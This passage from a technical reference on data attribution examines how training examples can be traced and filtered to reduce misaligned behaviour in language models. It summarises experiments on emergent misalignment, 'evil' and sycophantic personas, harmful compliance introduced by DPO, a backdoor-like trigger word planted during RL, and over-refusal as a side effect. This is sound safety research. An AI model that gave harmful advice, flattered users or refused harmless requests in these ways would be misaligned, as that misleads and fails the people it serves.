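They also trained a model on equal amounts of good and bad career advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence. The top fifth of the data by WildGuard's score contained more of the bad advice than the top fifth by influence, but removing the top fifth by influence left a slightly lower misalignment rate. This small advantage is only weak evidence that influence filters better, but it shows that a method can be worse at recognising bad advice without being worse at reducing its effects.

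A similar experiment had the opposite result. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples | Financial examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
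| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Shift in internal activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe (a classifier on internal activations) | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| True source of each example | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The amount of data removed probably explains much of the disagreement. Rosser and Lee removed exactly as many examples as there were harmful ones, so a method that recognised every harmful example would leave none behind. Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a dataset that was half bad advice. Even a perfect classifier would leave bad advice in three of every eight remaining examples, so it mattered which bad examples were removed. A developer who can do without all the data that look harmful may not need influence scores, provided those data include all the harmful examples.

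In Rosser and Lee's table, the activation method removed 191 fewer harmful financial examples than EK-FAC did, yet the misalignment rate after retraining was about half of EK-FAC's. The activation method may have found the examples that contributed more to the misalignment, but the table gives only one figure per method, so chance in training could account for some of the difference.

### Changing the questions and changing the model

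The strongest evidence that the metric sometimes matters little comes from varying the test questions. Paulo and colleagues divided their 44 questions into everyday interpersonal advice, persona and worldview (such as what the model would do as ruler of the world), and safety and harm. They computed influence from one group of questions at a time, filtered the data, retrained and measured misalignment on every group. Rankings from one group predicted misalignment on the others, and rankings from the group being tested did only slightly better. Rankings from 22 of the questions worked about as well as rankings from all 44.

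The agreement between the three groups of questions is reassuring for a developer who worries about having picked the wrong ones, but the same judge scored all three by the same rule, and the training data covered a single narrow subject. Different metrics can agree on such a dataset because its examples change the model in only a few ways. We can't tell from this result whether rankings for deception and for harmful advice would agree, or whether the three groups would still agree on a more varied dataset.

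Changing the model made more difference. On a similar dataset of bad automotive advice, influence rankings correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for most pairs of models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. On the career and educational datasets, some correlations were negative. Training the same model again with a different random seed gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness accounts for only part of the disagreement. If every model's scores are about as repeatable as this, correcting for the noise would raise the range of 0.3 to 0.6 to roughly 0.4 to 0.75.

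When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from another model and retrained, the gap between removing the most and least influential fifths was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. The other models' scores were still somewhat informative, and models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families. For these datasets, using scores from a different model would therefore weaken filtering more than using a different group of questions.

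### From a chosen response to an internal direction

Changing what the metric measures can reorder the data much more than changing only the questions. Kowal and colleagues compared two metrics using the same attribution method, EK-FAC. One was the loss on the responses that a judge had scored highest for a trait such as "evil", and the other was Concept Influence, their metric based on an internal direction for the trait. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three datasets, and less on a fourth.

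In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by topic, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. With the loss as the metric, the most influential topics for this response included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With the "evil" direction as the metric, they included conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression. The loss depends on every word of the response, including the asides, whereas the direction measures only the trait.

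Concept Influence still needs gradients and the Hessian, but Kowal and colleagues show that it reduces to something much simpler after a few approximations. Write v for the direction of the trait and a(x) for the activations at one layer when the model reads the test text x. The metric is v · a(x). By the chain rule, its gradient is J_xᵀv, where J_x holds the derivatives of those activations with respect to the parameters. The gradient of the loss on a training example z passes through the same layer, which gives J_zᵀt, where t is the rate at which the training loss changes with each activation. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

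**I ≈ −vᵀ (J_x J_zᵀ) t**

This has the same form as Li and colleagues' decomposition, with v as the metric signal, the matrix in brackets as the interaction kernel and t as the training signal. The next approximation replaces the kernel with the identity as well, leaving −v · t, which no longer includes the test text.

The vector −t is the direction in which training on z pushes the activations. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between the activations on the training answer y and on the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt p:

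**Projection difference = v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)]**

The simplest score, v · a(p, y), leaves out the model's own answer and is called the vector filter. It can rank examples differently from projection difference. Suppose one training answer scores 0.9 along the direction and the model's own answer scores 0.8, while another training answer scores 0.5 and the model's own scores −0.2. The vector filter ranks the first example higher (0.9 against 0.5). Projection difference ranks the second higher (0.7 against 0.1), because training on it would change the model more.

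Each approximation weakens the score as an estimate of cause and effect. The vector filter measures only how closely an example resembles the model's representation of the trait. That makes it more like WildGuard than like an influence function, although it uses the developer's own model.

To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half benign and half faulty. The faulty halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong mathematics. They then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a judge rate the new model for evil or sycophancy.

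For Qwen, Concept Influence changed the evil score more effectively than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The vector filter, which relies on resemblance between the training data and the trait, did well on the opinions and medical advice datasets. It sometimes failed completely on the wrong mathematics, because arithmetic mistakes do not look evil. For sycophancy, projection difference and Concept Influence both beat influence functions on every dataset, and projection difference was best on the opinions and medical advice. The original model already showed some sycophancy, so subtracting its own answer may have helped projection difference find the examples that would increase it.

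A small part of the data could have a large effect. Qwen had an evil score of only about 1% when trained on the full insecure code dataset, but Kowal and colleagues got about 10% by training it on a subset chosen for its influence. A developer who tested only the model trained on the full dataset would have seen almost no problem.

Kowal and colleagues report the filtering results for evil and sycophancy separately and do not count the examples that rank high for both, so these results do not show whether the two traits implicate the same examples. Successful filtering for both traits is weak evidence of overlap. Half of each dataset is faulty, so filtering by each trait could remove mostly faulty examples without removing the same ones.

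The simpler methods take much less time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with influence functions, excluding the time to estimate the Hessian. It took 142 seconds with projection difference, most of it spent generating the model's own answers, and 57 with the vector filter. A developer could therefore use the vector filter to screen a very large dataset, but might miss harmful examples that look harmless.

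### Real post-training data

The datasets discussed so far contain large amounts of deliberately bad data. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a behaviour that arose by accident. The open model OLMo 2 7B was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of accepted and rejected answers to teach a model to favour the accepted ones. Before DPO, OLMo refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "no more than 50 words".

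Xiao and Aranguri generated 150 harmful requests with this kind of formatting instruction. For each one, they subtracted the average activations on the old refusal from those on the new harmful answer. They used the average of these differences as their probe. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they then subtracted the average activations on the rejected response from those on the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched the probe's.

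Removing the 30,000 pairs (about 8%) that the probe ranked highest and retraining reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%, more than using a language model judge or a gradient-based method to choose the pairs. However, both alternatives did better than the probe in the test that removed the fewest pairs. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the probe's 30,000 pairs, instead of removing them, reduced the rate by 78%.

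The metric for these results was the rate of harmful answers to 120 requests, so it could not detect damage elsewhere. In other tests, removing the pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or on following instructions, while swapping the answers slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, possibly because the filter acted on only one end of the ranking. The lowest-ranked pairs stayed in the data, including one whose accepted answer refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

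Goodfire also found that the metric affected which language models looked responsible. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset. For each ranking method, Xiao and Aranguri identified the four models whose accepted answers were most overrepresented among the top 3,000 pairs, and every method produced a different set of four. One method differed from the original probe only in comparing each pair with the closest match among the 150 differences instead of with their average. Dropping every pair that involved the four models identified by this method reduced harmful answers by 84%, the best result of all. That does not prove that the method ranked individual pairs better, because dropping whole models removed many more pairs. If the 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs.

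Developers may be able to find some side effects of removing data before training. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that its predictions of which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken had an R² of 0.9 against what the model learned. A developer could use such predictions to look for behaviours that a planned removal would make worse, but would still have to choose which behaviours to predict.

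### When removing the top examples changes little

The same probe method failed on a different behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32% in OLMo 3 7B. Using the probe method to remove up to 60,000 of the about 260,000 training pairs hardly lowered the rate. Only 11 of the training conversations contain a factual correction by the user, and none of the 11 shows the model abandoning a correct answer.

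The training data were still responsible. In about half of the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted answer and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained with DPO on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the accepted and rejected answers reduced this to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across the whole dataset. If so, no ranking of individual pairs would help much, and it would be more useful to choose different models to write the answers.

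Rosser and Lee had similar trouble with most ordinary chatbot habits. They fine-tuned an earlier version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples from its post-training data and traced seven behaviours back to those examples, including using bold text, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviours, removing the highest-ranked 10% or 25% of examples was generally no better than removing random ones, whichever attribution method they used. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the highest-ranked 10% did not make the model say it less.

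When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared. They suggest that the model had already learned them in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. If so, most of the responsible data would lie outside the dataset they were filtering.

Refusal was the exception. Training on coding problems did not increase it, removing the top examples reduced it, and adding the top quarter of examples to the coding problems restored it. The harmful compliance that Xiao and Aranguri traced also involves refusals, and many of the training pairs show a model refusing or complying. Removing data may therefore work best when the examples demonstrate the behaviour directly, but a few behaviours in one family of models are not enough to establish this.

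### Web documents that activate a persona feature

Some researchers suspect that emergent misalignment strengthens a harmful persona the model learned from the web in its original training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text such a persona might come from. For each of four models, they compared the effects of fine-tuning on harmful advice and on good advice, using sparse autoencoders to find internal features that the harmful advice had strengthened. Adding one of these features to the activations of an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

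Vetter and colleagues' attribution metric was how strongly a document activated such a feature, averaged over the document's words. They ranked a million web documents by this metric, and the top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

They then tested whether fine-tuning on these documents would cause misalignment. For three features, they selected suitable documents, cleaned them up and paired them with matching prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new prompts and answers inspired by the same documents, fine-tuning on those raised the rate to about 10% in two models, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Answers inspired by random documents produced less misalignment (3.96% against 10.42% for Gemma 3), so the content of the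 selected documents mattered, but it was not enough without the format of a conversation or the style of a language model.

After fine-tuning on the raw documents, the activation of the targeted feature rose in 21 of 23 cases. A developer who judged the attribution by this activation would conclude that it had worked, but one who used the misalignment rate would conclude that it had failed.

Neither result shows where the persona came from. The original training data of these models are not public, so Vetter and colleagues searched a different collection of web pages. They also added documents to a finished model instead of removing them from its original training. A document could have helped form the persona early in training, even if adding it to the finished model does not bring the persona out. Training the models from scratch without such documents would test this directly, but they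 could not afford it.

### Online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. It writes several answers, called rollouts, to a prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Removing some rollouts changes what the model writes later, so a developer cannot delete them and keep the rest of the data the same.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to test whether attribution could find its cause. A short round of supervised training linked the made-up word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, some rollouts containing "QZXBT" received a bonus. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rollouts that had received the bonus lowered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points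 in three runs, while removing the same number of random rollouts changed nothing.

About 40% of the rollouts that attribution ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking rollouts only by the size of the gradient, with no metric of the behaviour, did about as well (between 39% and 42%). This is because the training algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the others for the same prompt, so a group with equal rewards produces no gradient. The bonus made rewards unequal, which produced large gradients. Within the early period when the model was learning, no method did noticeably better than chance.

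These scores treated all the rollouts in a training step alike, so Nautiyal also scored individual rollouts, correcting for the probability the model assigned to each text. For one model, the AUROC was 0.624, apparently better than chance, but it was only 0.526 on a fresh set of rollouts from the same model. Whether the scores appeared to beat chance could therefore depend on which set a developer tested.

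The choice of metric mattered even for a single word. When the metric used "QZXBT" where it occurred in the model's answers, its gradient had a cosine of between 0.11 and 0.30 with the training gradient for that word. When the metric used the same word placed artificially at the start of an answer, the cosine was close to zero in two runs and −0.11 in the third. A behaviour tied to one made-up word is much simpler than sycophancy, and the model was small, so attribution could work better or worse in realistic cases. Still, researchers can easily compare any attribution method with a ranking that ignores the behaviour.

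### What a retraining check settles

A retraining check can show that, under a given training process, removing a specific set of data changes a given metric more than removing random data does. This result applies to the set as a whole and does not show that each example in it contributed.

The retraining check needs enough training runs to detect the effect. At a misalignment rate of 45%, sampling 440 answers from one model gives a standard error of about 2.4 points. The difference between two models then has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a fall of 5 points could easily be chance. With 12 models in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point. These standard errors leave out variation between training runs, which makes single runs even less reliable.

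A metric can also fall because the retraining went badly. Rosser and Lee found one removal that seemed to stop their model from citing ethical frameworks. But fine-tuning had largely failed to turn that model into an assistant, which they discovered only because they had also measured other behaviours and found that it scored like the original on all of those too.

Most importantly, the check depends on the metric that the developer uses to score the new model. Paulo and colleagues used the same judge to compute the influence scores and to evaluate the retrained models, so a bias in the judge, such as milder scores for hedged answers, would affect both. Computing influence from half of the questions guards against fitting the ranking to particular questions, but not against a bias in the judge. The judge's scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of another language model, GPT-4.1-mini,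 but that model could share the same bias.

A stronger test would rank the data by two metrics, filter separately by each ranking, and score all the retrained models on both metrics. If filtering by either ranking lowered both metrics about equally, the choice of metric would matter little for that dataset. If filtering by each ranking lowered only the metric behind it, the developer would have to decide which behaviour to reduce. Paulo and colleagues' comparison of question groups comes close to this design, but it varies only the questions. Another version could compare a metric for deception with one for harmful advice, using human ratings for at least one so that both do not depend on the same judge.

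## Ways of choosing data to change when the metrics disagree

When metrics of misbehaviour rank training examples differently, a developer needs a rule for turning the rankings into one change to the data. The four-example calculation shows how the main rules differ. Examples a, b, c and d score 3, 1, −2 and −2 on metric 1, and −1, 3, −2 and 0 on metric 2. A positive score means the example raises misbehaviour. The table gives the single example each rule would remove and the effect on each metric after retraining, in the metric's original units.

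| Rule | Example removed | Change in metric 1 | Change in metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use metric 1 alone | a | −1 | +0.33 |
| Remove only what both metrics implicate | b | −0.33 | −1 |
| Add the two metrics | b | −0.33 | −1 |
| Multiply metric 1 by five, then add | a | −1 | +0.33 |
| Make the worst effect as good as possible | b | −0.33 | −1 |
| Attribute a common factor (standardised scores) | b | −0.33 | −1 |
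| Report separate lists | a or b, as a person decides | | |

Most of the rules choose b because it is the only example that raises both metrics. If the developer had to keep b, these rules would no longer agree. The equal-weight sum would remove a, while the shared rule and the worst-case rule would remove nothing, because removing any other example makes at least one metric worse.

The developer can also change an example's weight instead of deleting it. Example c lowers both metrics, and doubling its weight would lower each by 0.4. By the worst-case rule, this is better than removing b, which lowers metric 1 by only 0.33. Some conflicts between metrics therefore arise only because the developer hasn't considered alternatives to deletion.

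### Fixing one metric in advance

A developer can choose one metric before attributing the misbehaviour to any data and justify the choice by the harm at stake, much as some writers on fairness choose a criterion to suit the decision. This works best when one harm clearly outweighs the rest. For example, a team building a medical assistant might reasonably care more about dangerous advice than about flattery.

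With only one metric to trace, the team can trace the behaviour itself instead of a more convenient surrogate. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, selected fine-tuning data by its estimated effect on the real evaluation score, such as the share of generated programs that pass their tests. Because such scores have no usable gradient, they used a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique that estimates from sampled answers how the average score changes with the model's parameters. Models trained on their selections outperformed those trained on selections based on loss, and often outperformed models trained on the full dataset. This supports tracing the chosen metric directly, but it doesn't help the team decide which metric to choose.

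Changing the data can cause harm that the chosen metric does not measure. A developer who removes a and never computes metric 2 will not find out that it rose. Filtering web text for quality can cause a similar problem. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* reports that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks, possibly because the filter optimised a proxy for quality too strongly.

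As a safeguard, the developer can set a tolerance, which limits how much any other metric may rise, and remove the data that lowers the main metric most within that limit. In the four-example case, the developer would remove b with a tolerance of 0.2 on metric 2, and a with a tolerance of 0.5. The tolerance is still a judgement about how much of one harm to accept for less of another, but other people can see it and object to it.

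### Changing only what every metric implicates

The best argument for removing only the examples that two judges both implicate is that these examples are less likely to have been selected because of either judge's bias. One judge might score long answers too low, for instance, while the other scores blunt answers too low.

Teams that choose which examples to keep, rather than which to delete, can use a stricter version of the rule and train only on examples that every metric favours. This version removes contested examples, such as example a, that would stay in the dataset if the team deleted only what every metric implicates.

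Research on training with several objectives has tested the stricter version, with mixed results. Each pair of answers in the data has a separate preference label for each objective, and a pair is conflicting if its labels disagree, for example when one answer is more helpful and the other more harmless. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) varied the proportion of conflicting pairs and found that they made it harder for DPO to reach good trade-offs between objectives.

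By contrast, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* that excluding conflicting preference pairs lowered the average reward for all three models on all three datasets. Their method chooses which pairs to label on a fixed budget, and the version with the exclusion spent the same budget on other pairs. Without the exclusion, conflicting pairs made up between 29% and 80% of the pairs the method chose, depending on the dataset.

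They explain this by how much training on a label can change the model. If an objective prefers the first answer in a pair with probability p and the model prefers it with probability q, the expected update is proportional to the gap between p and q. Suppose p is 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Then q must differ from at least one of them by 0.25 or more, so at least one label produces an expected update. When the objectives agree, q can match both, and neither label does. But training on both labels of a conflicting pair can also have no expected effect, because the two updates cancel at q = 0.55. The experiment is therefore stronger support for keeping conflicting pairs than this argument is.

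The experiment's effect was large mainly for two models on the dataset with two objectives. The same reward models both labelled the data and scored the results, and the training method was designed to handle conflicts, unlike ordinary DPO. Despite these limits, the results are a reason not to discard contested examples automatically, but they are not evidence against deleting only the examples held responsible under every metric.

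That milder rule can select too little data. If two unrelated metrics each flag a fifth of the data, only 4% is flagged by both, and with three such metrics the overlap falls to 0.8%. The rule can also miss faults that only one metric detects. Li and colleagues found that the answer metrics identified corrupted answers while the explanation loss barely did, so a developer who changed only the data flagged by both kinds of metric would have left many corrupted answers in place.

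### Weighted scores and their units

Adding the metrics makes sense when they are noisy measures of the same construct, or when the developer can say how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another. Without such an exchange rate, the data selected depends on the units each metric is measured in. In the four-example case, the sum selects example a whenever metric 1 has more than twice the weight of metric 2.

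Influence scores differ greatly in size between tasks. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected fine-tuning data for Llama-3-8B to improve seven benchmarks at once. They used the same number of test questions for each benchmark, but the average influence was far higher on some than on others. The usual rule ranks each training example by its highest average influence on any one benchmark, and it mostly selected examples for the general-knowledge exam MMLU. Even so, the resulting model did no better on MMLU than one trained on randomly selected data.

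Their remedy, called BIDS, has two parts. For each test question, it subtracts the average influence and divides by the standard deviation, which puts all the questions on one scale. It then selects examples one at a time. If A(i, j) is the standardised influence of training example i on question j, it picks the example with the largest value of

**max over j of [A(i, j) − average of A(k, j) over the examples k already selected]**

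This favours examples that help with questions the current selection covers poorly. The table shows the average over the seven benchmarks after training on 10% of the data.

| How they selected the examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 44.9 |
| Highest average influence on any benchmark | 44.4 |
| Sum of influences | 44.6 |
| Highest influence on any question | 45.0 |
| The same, after standardising | 45.6 |
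| BIDS (standardising and selecting one at a time) | 46.0 |

The differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them. About two thirds of the gain over random selection comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. IFEval also explains why a model trained for four epochs on 15% of the data scored higher (47.1) than the best model trained on all of it (46.9). On the other six benchmarks, the smaller dataset gave an average of 51.0 and the full dataset 51.8. The claim that less data was better therefore depends on IFEval counting for a seventh of the overall average.

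Standardising would make the choice of units irrelevant in the four-example case. Dividing each column of scores by its standard deviation and then adding gives 0.88 for a and 2.07 for b, whether or not metric 1 is first multiplied by five. But standardising gives the metrics equal spread even though the harms they measure may not be equal. If the training data hardly affect one metric, standardising magnifies its scores, including the noise, until they count as much as the others.

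Answer length may be one cause of the differences in scale. Across six of the seven benchmarks, those with shorter answers had higher average influence (a correlation of −0.77), and MMLU had the shortest answers and the highest influence. There was no clear pattern within individual benchmarks, so length is only part of the explanation. Still, a developer who adds a yes-or-no test of sycophancy to a test of long-form advice could accidentally give sycophancy more weight.

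Optimising a combined score can also improve some of its components more than others. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that optimising a single combined reward tends to favour whichever objectives are easiest to improve. A developer who removes data until a composite index reaches its target may therefore have improved mainly the easiest metrics in the index.

### Making the worst effect as good as possible

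The worst-case rule suits a developer who is unwilling to let any metric get worse. Whether a change makes a metric worse does not depend on the metric's units, so the rule is more robust than a weighted sum in this respect. However, the units can affect which change the rule favours when several changes improve every metric. Suppose one removal lowers the two metrics by 1 and 3, and another lowers them by 2 and 1.5. The rule favours the second removal because its smallest gain is larger (1.5 against 1). If the first metric is multiplied by five, the rule favours the first removal instead (3 against 1.5).

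An average can hide a large loss on one objective. In one experiment by Vu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B had two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing labels at random gave an average reward of 8.27 but only 3.79 on the weaker objective. A method called APO gave a lower average (7.87) but a higher reward on the weaker objective (5.30), so the two metrics rank the methods differently. The comparison is rough because the rewards for the two objectives need not be on the same scale, so a developer would do better to compare changes from a common starting point than final levels.

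Noise is the main weakness of this rule. Suppose removing some data has no effect on any of ten metrics, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. On average, the worst of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 points worse than the true value, so the rule will reject many harmless changes. One badly designed metric can also block every useful removal.

Developers can apply the same idea to training updates instead of the data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that a weighted loss may miss updates that would improve every objective. They use a form of conflict-averse gradient descent, which searches near the average update for one that better improves the objective that gains least. In summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, their method achieved better trade-offs than existing multi-objective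 methods.

### Attributing a common factor

If several metrics share a cause, such as a general tendency to give harmful answers, a developer could estimate that common factor and trace it to training data, instead of doing so for any single metric. Biases that affect only one metric would then count for less. The developer needs at least three metrics, because two provide only one covariance, which isn't enough to determine how strongly each metric depends on the factor.

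The table at the start of this section uses a simpler substitute, the first principal component of the standardised scores, which always gives two positively correlated metrics equal weight. In the four-example case it accounts for 63% of the variation, little more than the 50% expected if the metrics were unrelated. A developer can always compute a "common factor", even when the metrics are only weakly related.

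The rule also gives little weight to harms that vary independently of the others. Deception did so partly in the EMERGE benchmark, so a factor estimated from its eight behaviours would give less weight to data that mainly teaches deception. If the same judge scored every metric, the factor would also include that judge's biases. No study seems to have attributed a common factor of several misbehaviour metrics to training data and then retrained, so this rule has the least evidence behind it.

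### Separate lists and an accountable person

A developer can also list the data implicated by each metric separately and have a named person decide what to change. This suits metrics that represent different harms with no agreed way to weigh them against each other, such as dangerous medical advice and political bias. The person can see when removing a training example would reduce one harm but increase another, which a single combined ranking would hide. Separate lists would suit Li and colleagues' corrupted answers and explanations, since a different metric worked best for each fault and a developer would want to repair both.

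The person deciding which data to remove may not be able to judge the examples by reading them, because how harmful an example looks is different from how much harm it causes. Besides each metric's list of examples to remove, they need the predicted effect of each removal on every metric. They may also choose the most convenient list, perhaps because it spares an expensive dataset, and justify the choice afterwards. Removing everything on every list avoids the choice but discards more data. Two lists that each contain a fifth of the dataset could together cover up to 40% of it.

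### Rewriting instead of deleting

These rules select examples, but the developer must still decide what to do with them. Rewriting an example instead of deleting it can sometimes remove the conflict between the metrics. Suppose someone could edit example a so that its metric 1 score fell from 3 to 0 and its metric 2 score stayed at −1. Metric 1 would fall by 0.75 and metric 2 would not change, whereas deleting a would make metric 2 worse.

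Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared rewriting training examples with deleting the same examples or giving them extra weight. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models, with one to seven billion parameters, on 64,000 ordinary training examples. For each model, they used influence functions to find the 1,600 examples that most encouraged abstention and the 1,600 that most discouraged it. They then deleted a group, doubled its weight, or replaced its answers with short statements that the question could not be answered.

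Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and doing this to more examples did not reliably help. Rewriting examples increased abstention in all four models, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten. The table shows recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained) followed by precision (the share of its abstentions that were correct).

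| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Most encouraging rewritten | Most discouraging rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% / 66% | 39% / 66% | 43% / 63% | 49% / 62% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% / 75% | 48% / 67% | 56% / 69% | 63% / 64% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% / 73% | 47% / 72% | 63% / 66% | 49% / 72% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% / 77% | 50% / 73% | 60% / 71% | 63% / 68% |

These results show that influence scores can identify examples worth changing, but they are weaker evidence about which data caused the original behaviour. The effect of replacing an example z with a rewritten version z′ depends on I(z′) − I(z), and much of it may come from the new answer. Rewriting worked even on examples that were already supposed to encourage abstention, so its success doesn't show that the old answers caused the behaviour.

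The examples that most resemble the behaviour are not always the best ones to rewrite. Luo and colleagues also selected examples by how strongly the model's internal activations indicated that the question was unanswerable. Rewriting those examples to encourage abstention had a much smaller effect, probably because many of them already contained an abstention.

The side effects were moderate for abstention. Precision fell in every model, so some of the new abstentions were mistakes. The gains were largest on the two kinds of unanswerable question used to compute the influence scores. For the smallest model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 38.7% to about 36%, but rewriting random examples lowered it just as much, and scores on three other general tests hardly changed.

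Safety refusals showed a clearer trade-off between metrics. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the examples that most encouraged OLMo2-7B to refuse harmful requests, its safety score on one set of harmful requests rose from 0.792 to 0.880, but its score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting random examples left the XSTest score at 0.504, and deleting random examples raised it to 0.600. Small differences on XSTest therefore mean little, but a fall this large is hard to attribute to noise.

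Developers also need to check what a metric measures. In the same experiment, the score on harmless requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark rose from 0.644 to 0.764, which is an improvement by the paper's convention. But when Luo and colleagues trained the model to comply with requests instead, this score fell to about 0.3. If it measured willingness to answer harmless requests, it should have risen. The score may instead count refusals, in which case the increase is another side effect.

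Rewriting does not always work. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from their training data, and the model used bold just as often. A commenter on their post reported that removing the markers from the right data did reduce bold text in a quick replication, so the failure may depend on which examples the developer edits. Rewriting answers as abstentions or refusals is also unusually easy, since one stock sentence can replace almost any answer. Luo and colleagues did not test correcting harmful advice, which requires a good answer to each question.

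### A procedure for a development team

No study seems to have tested a complete procedure for choosing data when metrics disagree. The procedure below combines experimental results with this reference's own inferences.

1. **State the construct and the harm.** For harmful advice, this includes deciding whether extra refusals count as an improvement. This step is an inference from the problems of measurement invariance.

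2. **List rival metrics.** They should differ in their prompts, scoring and judges, and they should include the opposite error, such as refusing harmless requests. The team should set at least one aside for the final test. Li and colleagues' experiments support trying several metrics, since none was best for every task and method. Setting one aside is an inference.

3. **Compare the disagreement between metrics with the disagreement between seeds.** The team trains two models that differ only in their random seed and ranks the data by each metric on each model. It then correlates metric 1 on the first model with metric 2 on the second, because two rankings from one model share its random quirks and agree too well. Suppose this correlation is 0.4, while each metric correlates at 0.8 with itself across the two models. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives 0.5 as an estimate of the agreement without noise,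 so the metrics really do differ.

The rankings of the career advice data varied somewhat between seeds, which supports expecting such noise, but using it as a standard for comparing metrics is an inference. The team can also first run a check that takes less compute, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) does, by counting how often two scoring models rank a pair of answers in the same order. Agreement near 50% suggests that the metrics are unrelated, and agreement well below 50% suggests that improving one will usually harm the other.

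Rankings that agree closely can still be wrong. In Habibi and colleagues' study of refusals, the two sets of harmful prompts produced similar rankings but separated the refusal examples from the helpful ones by only 0.08 to 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 for the mixed set.

4. **Choose the rule before seeing the lists.** If the metrics agree about as well as the seeds do, the cheapest metric will probably do. If they disagree but are meant to measure one construct, a standardised sum is reasonable. For different harms, the team could use one main metric with tolerances for the others, or separate lists with a named decision-maker. It should also write down the weights, the tolerances and how much data it will change. This is all inference, but the reason for doing it early is simple arithmetic. A team that tries ten useless combinations of metric and rule, each with a 5% chance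 of appearing to work, has a 40% chance of at least one false success if the trials are independent.

5. **Choose the change on a small scale.** The team can try deletion, rewriting and additional good examples on a smaller model before committing to one. Luo and colleagues' results support including rewriting, at least for abstention and refusal. They are also a warning about the apparent ease of giving c more weight, since doubling the weight of real examples was unreliable. A smaller model can be a useful guide. The 1,600 examples that most encouraged abstention in OLMo2-1B included 41.5% of those for OLMo2-7B, compared with 2.5% expected by chance, and rewriting the smaller model's selections generally worked better in the other models than rewriting random examples.

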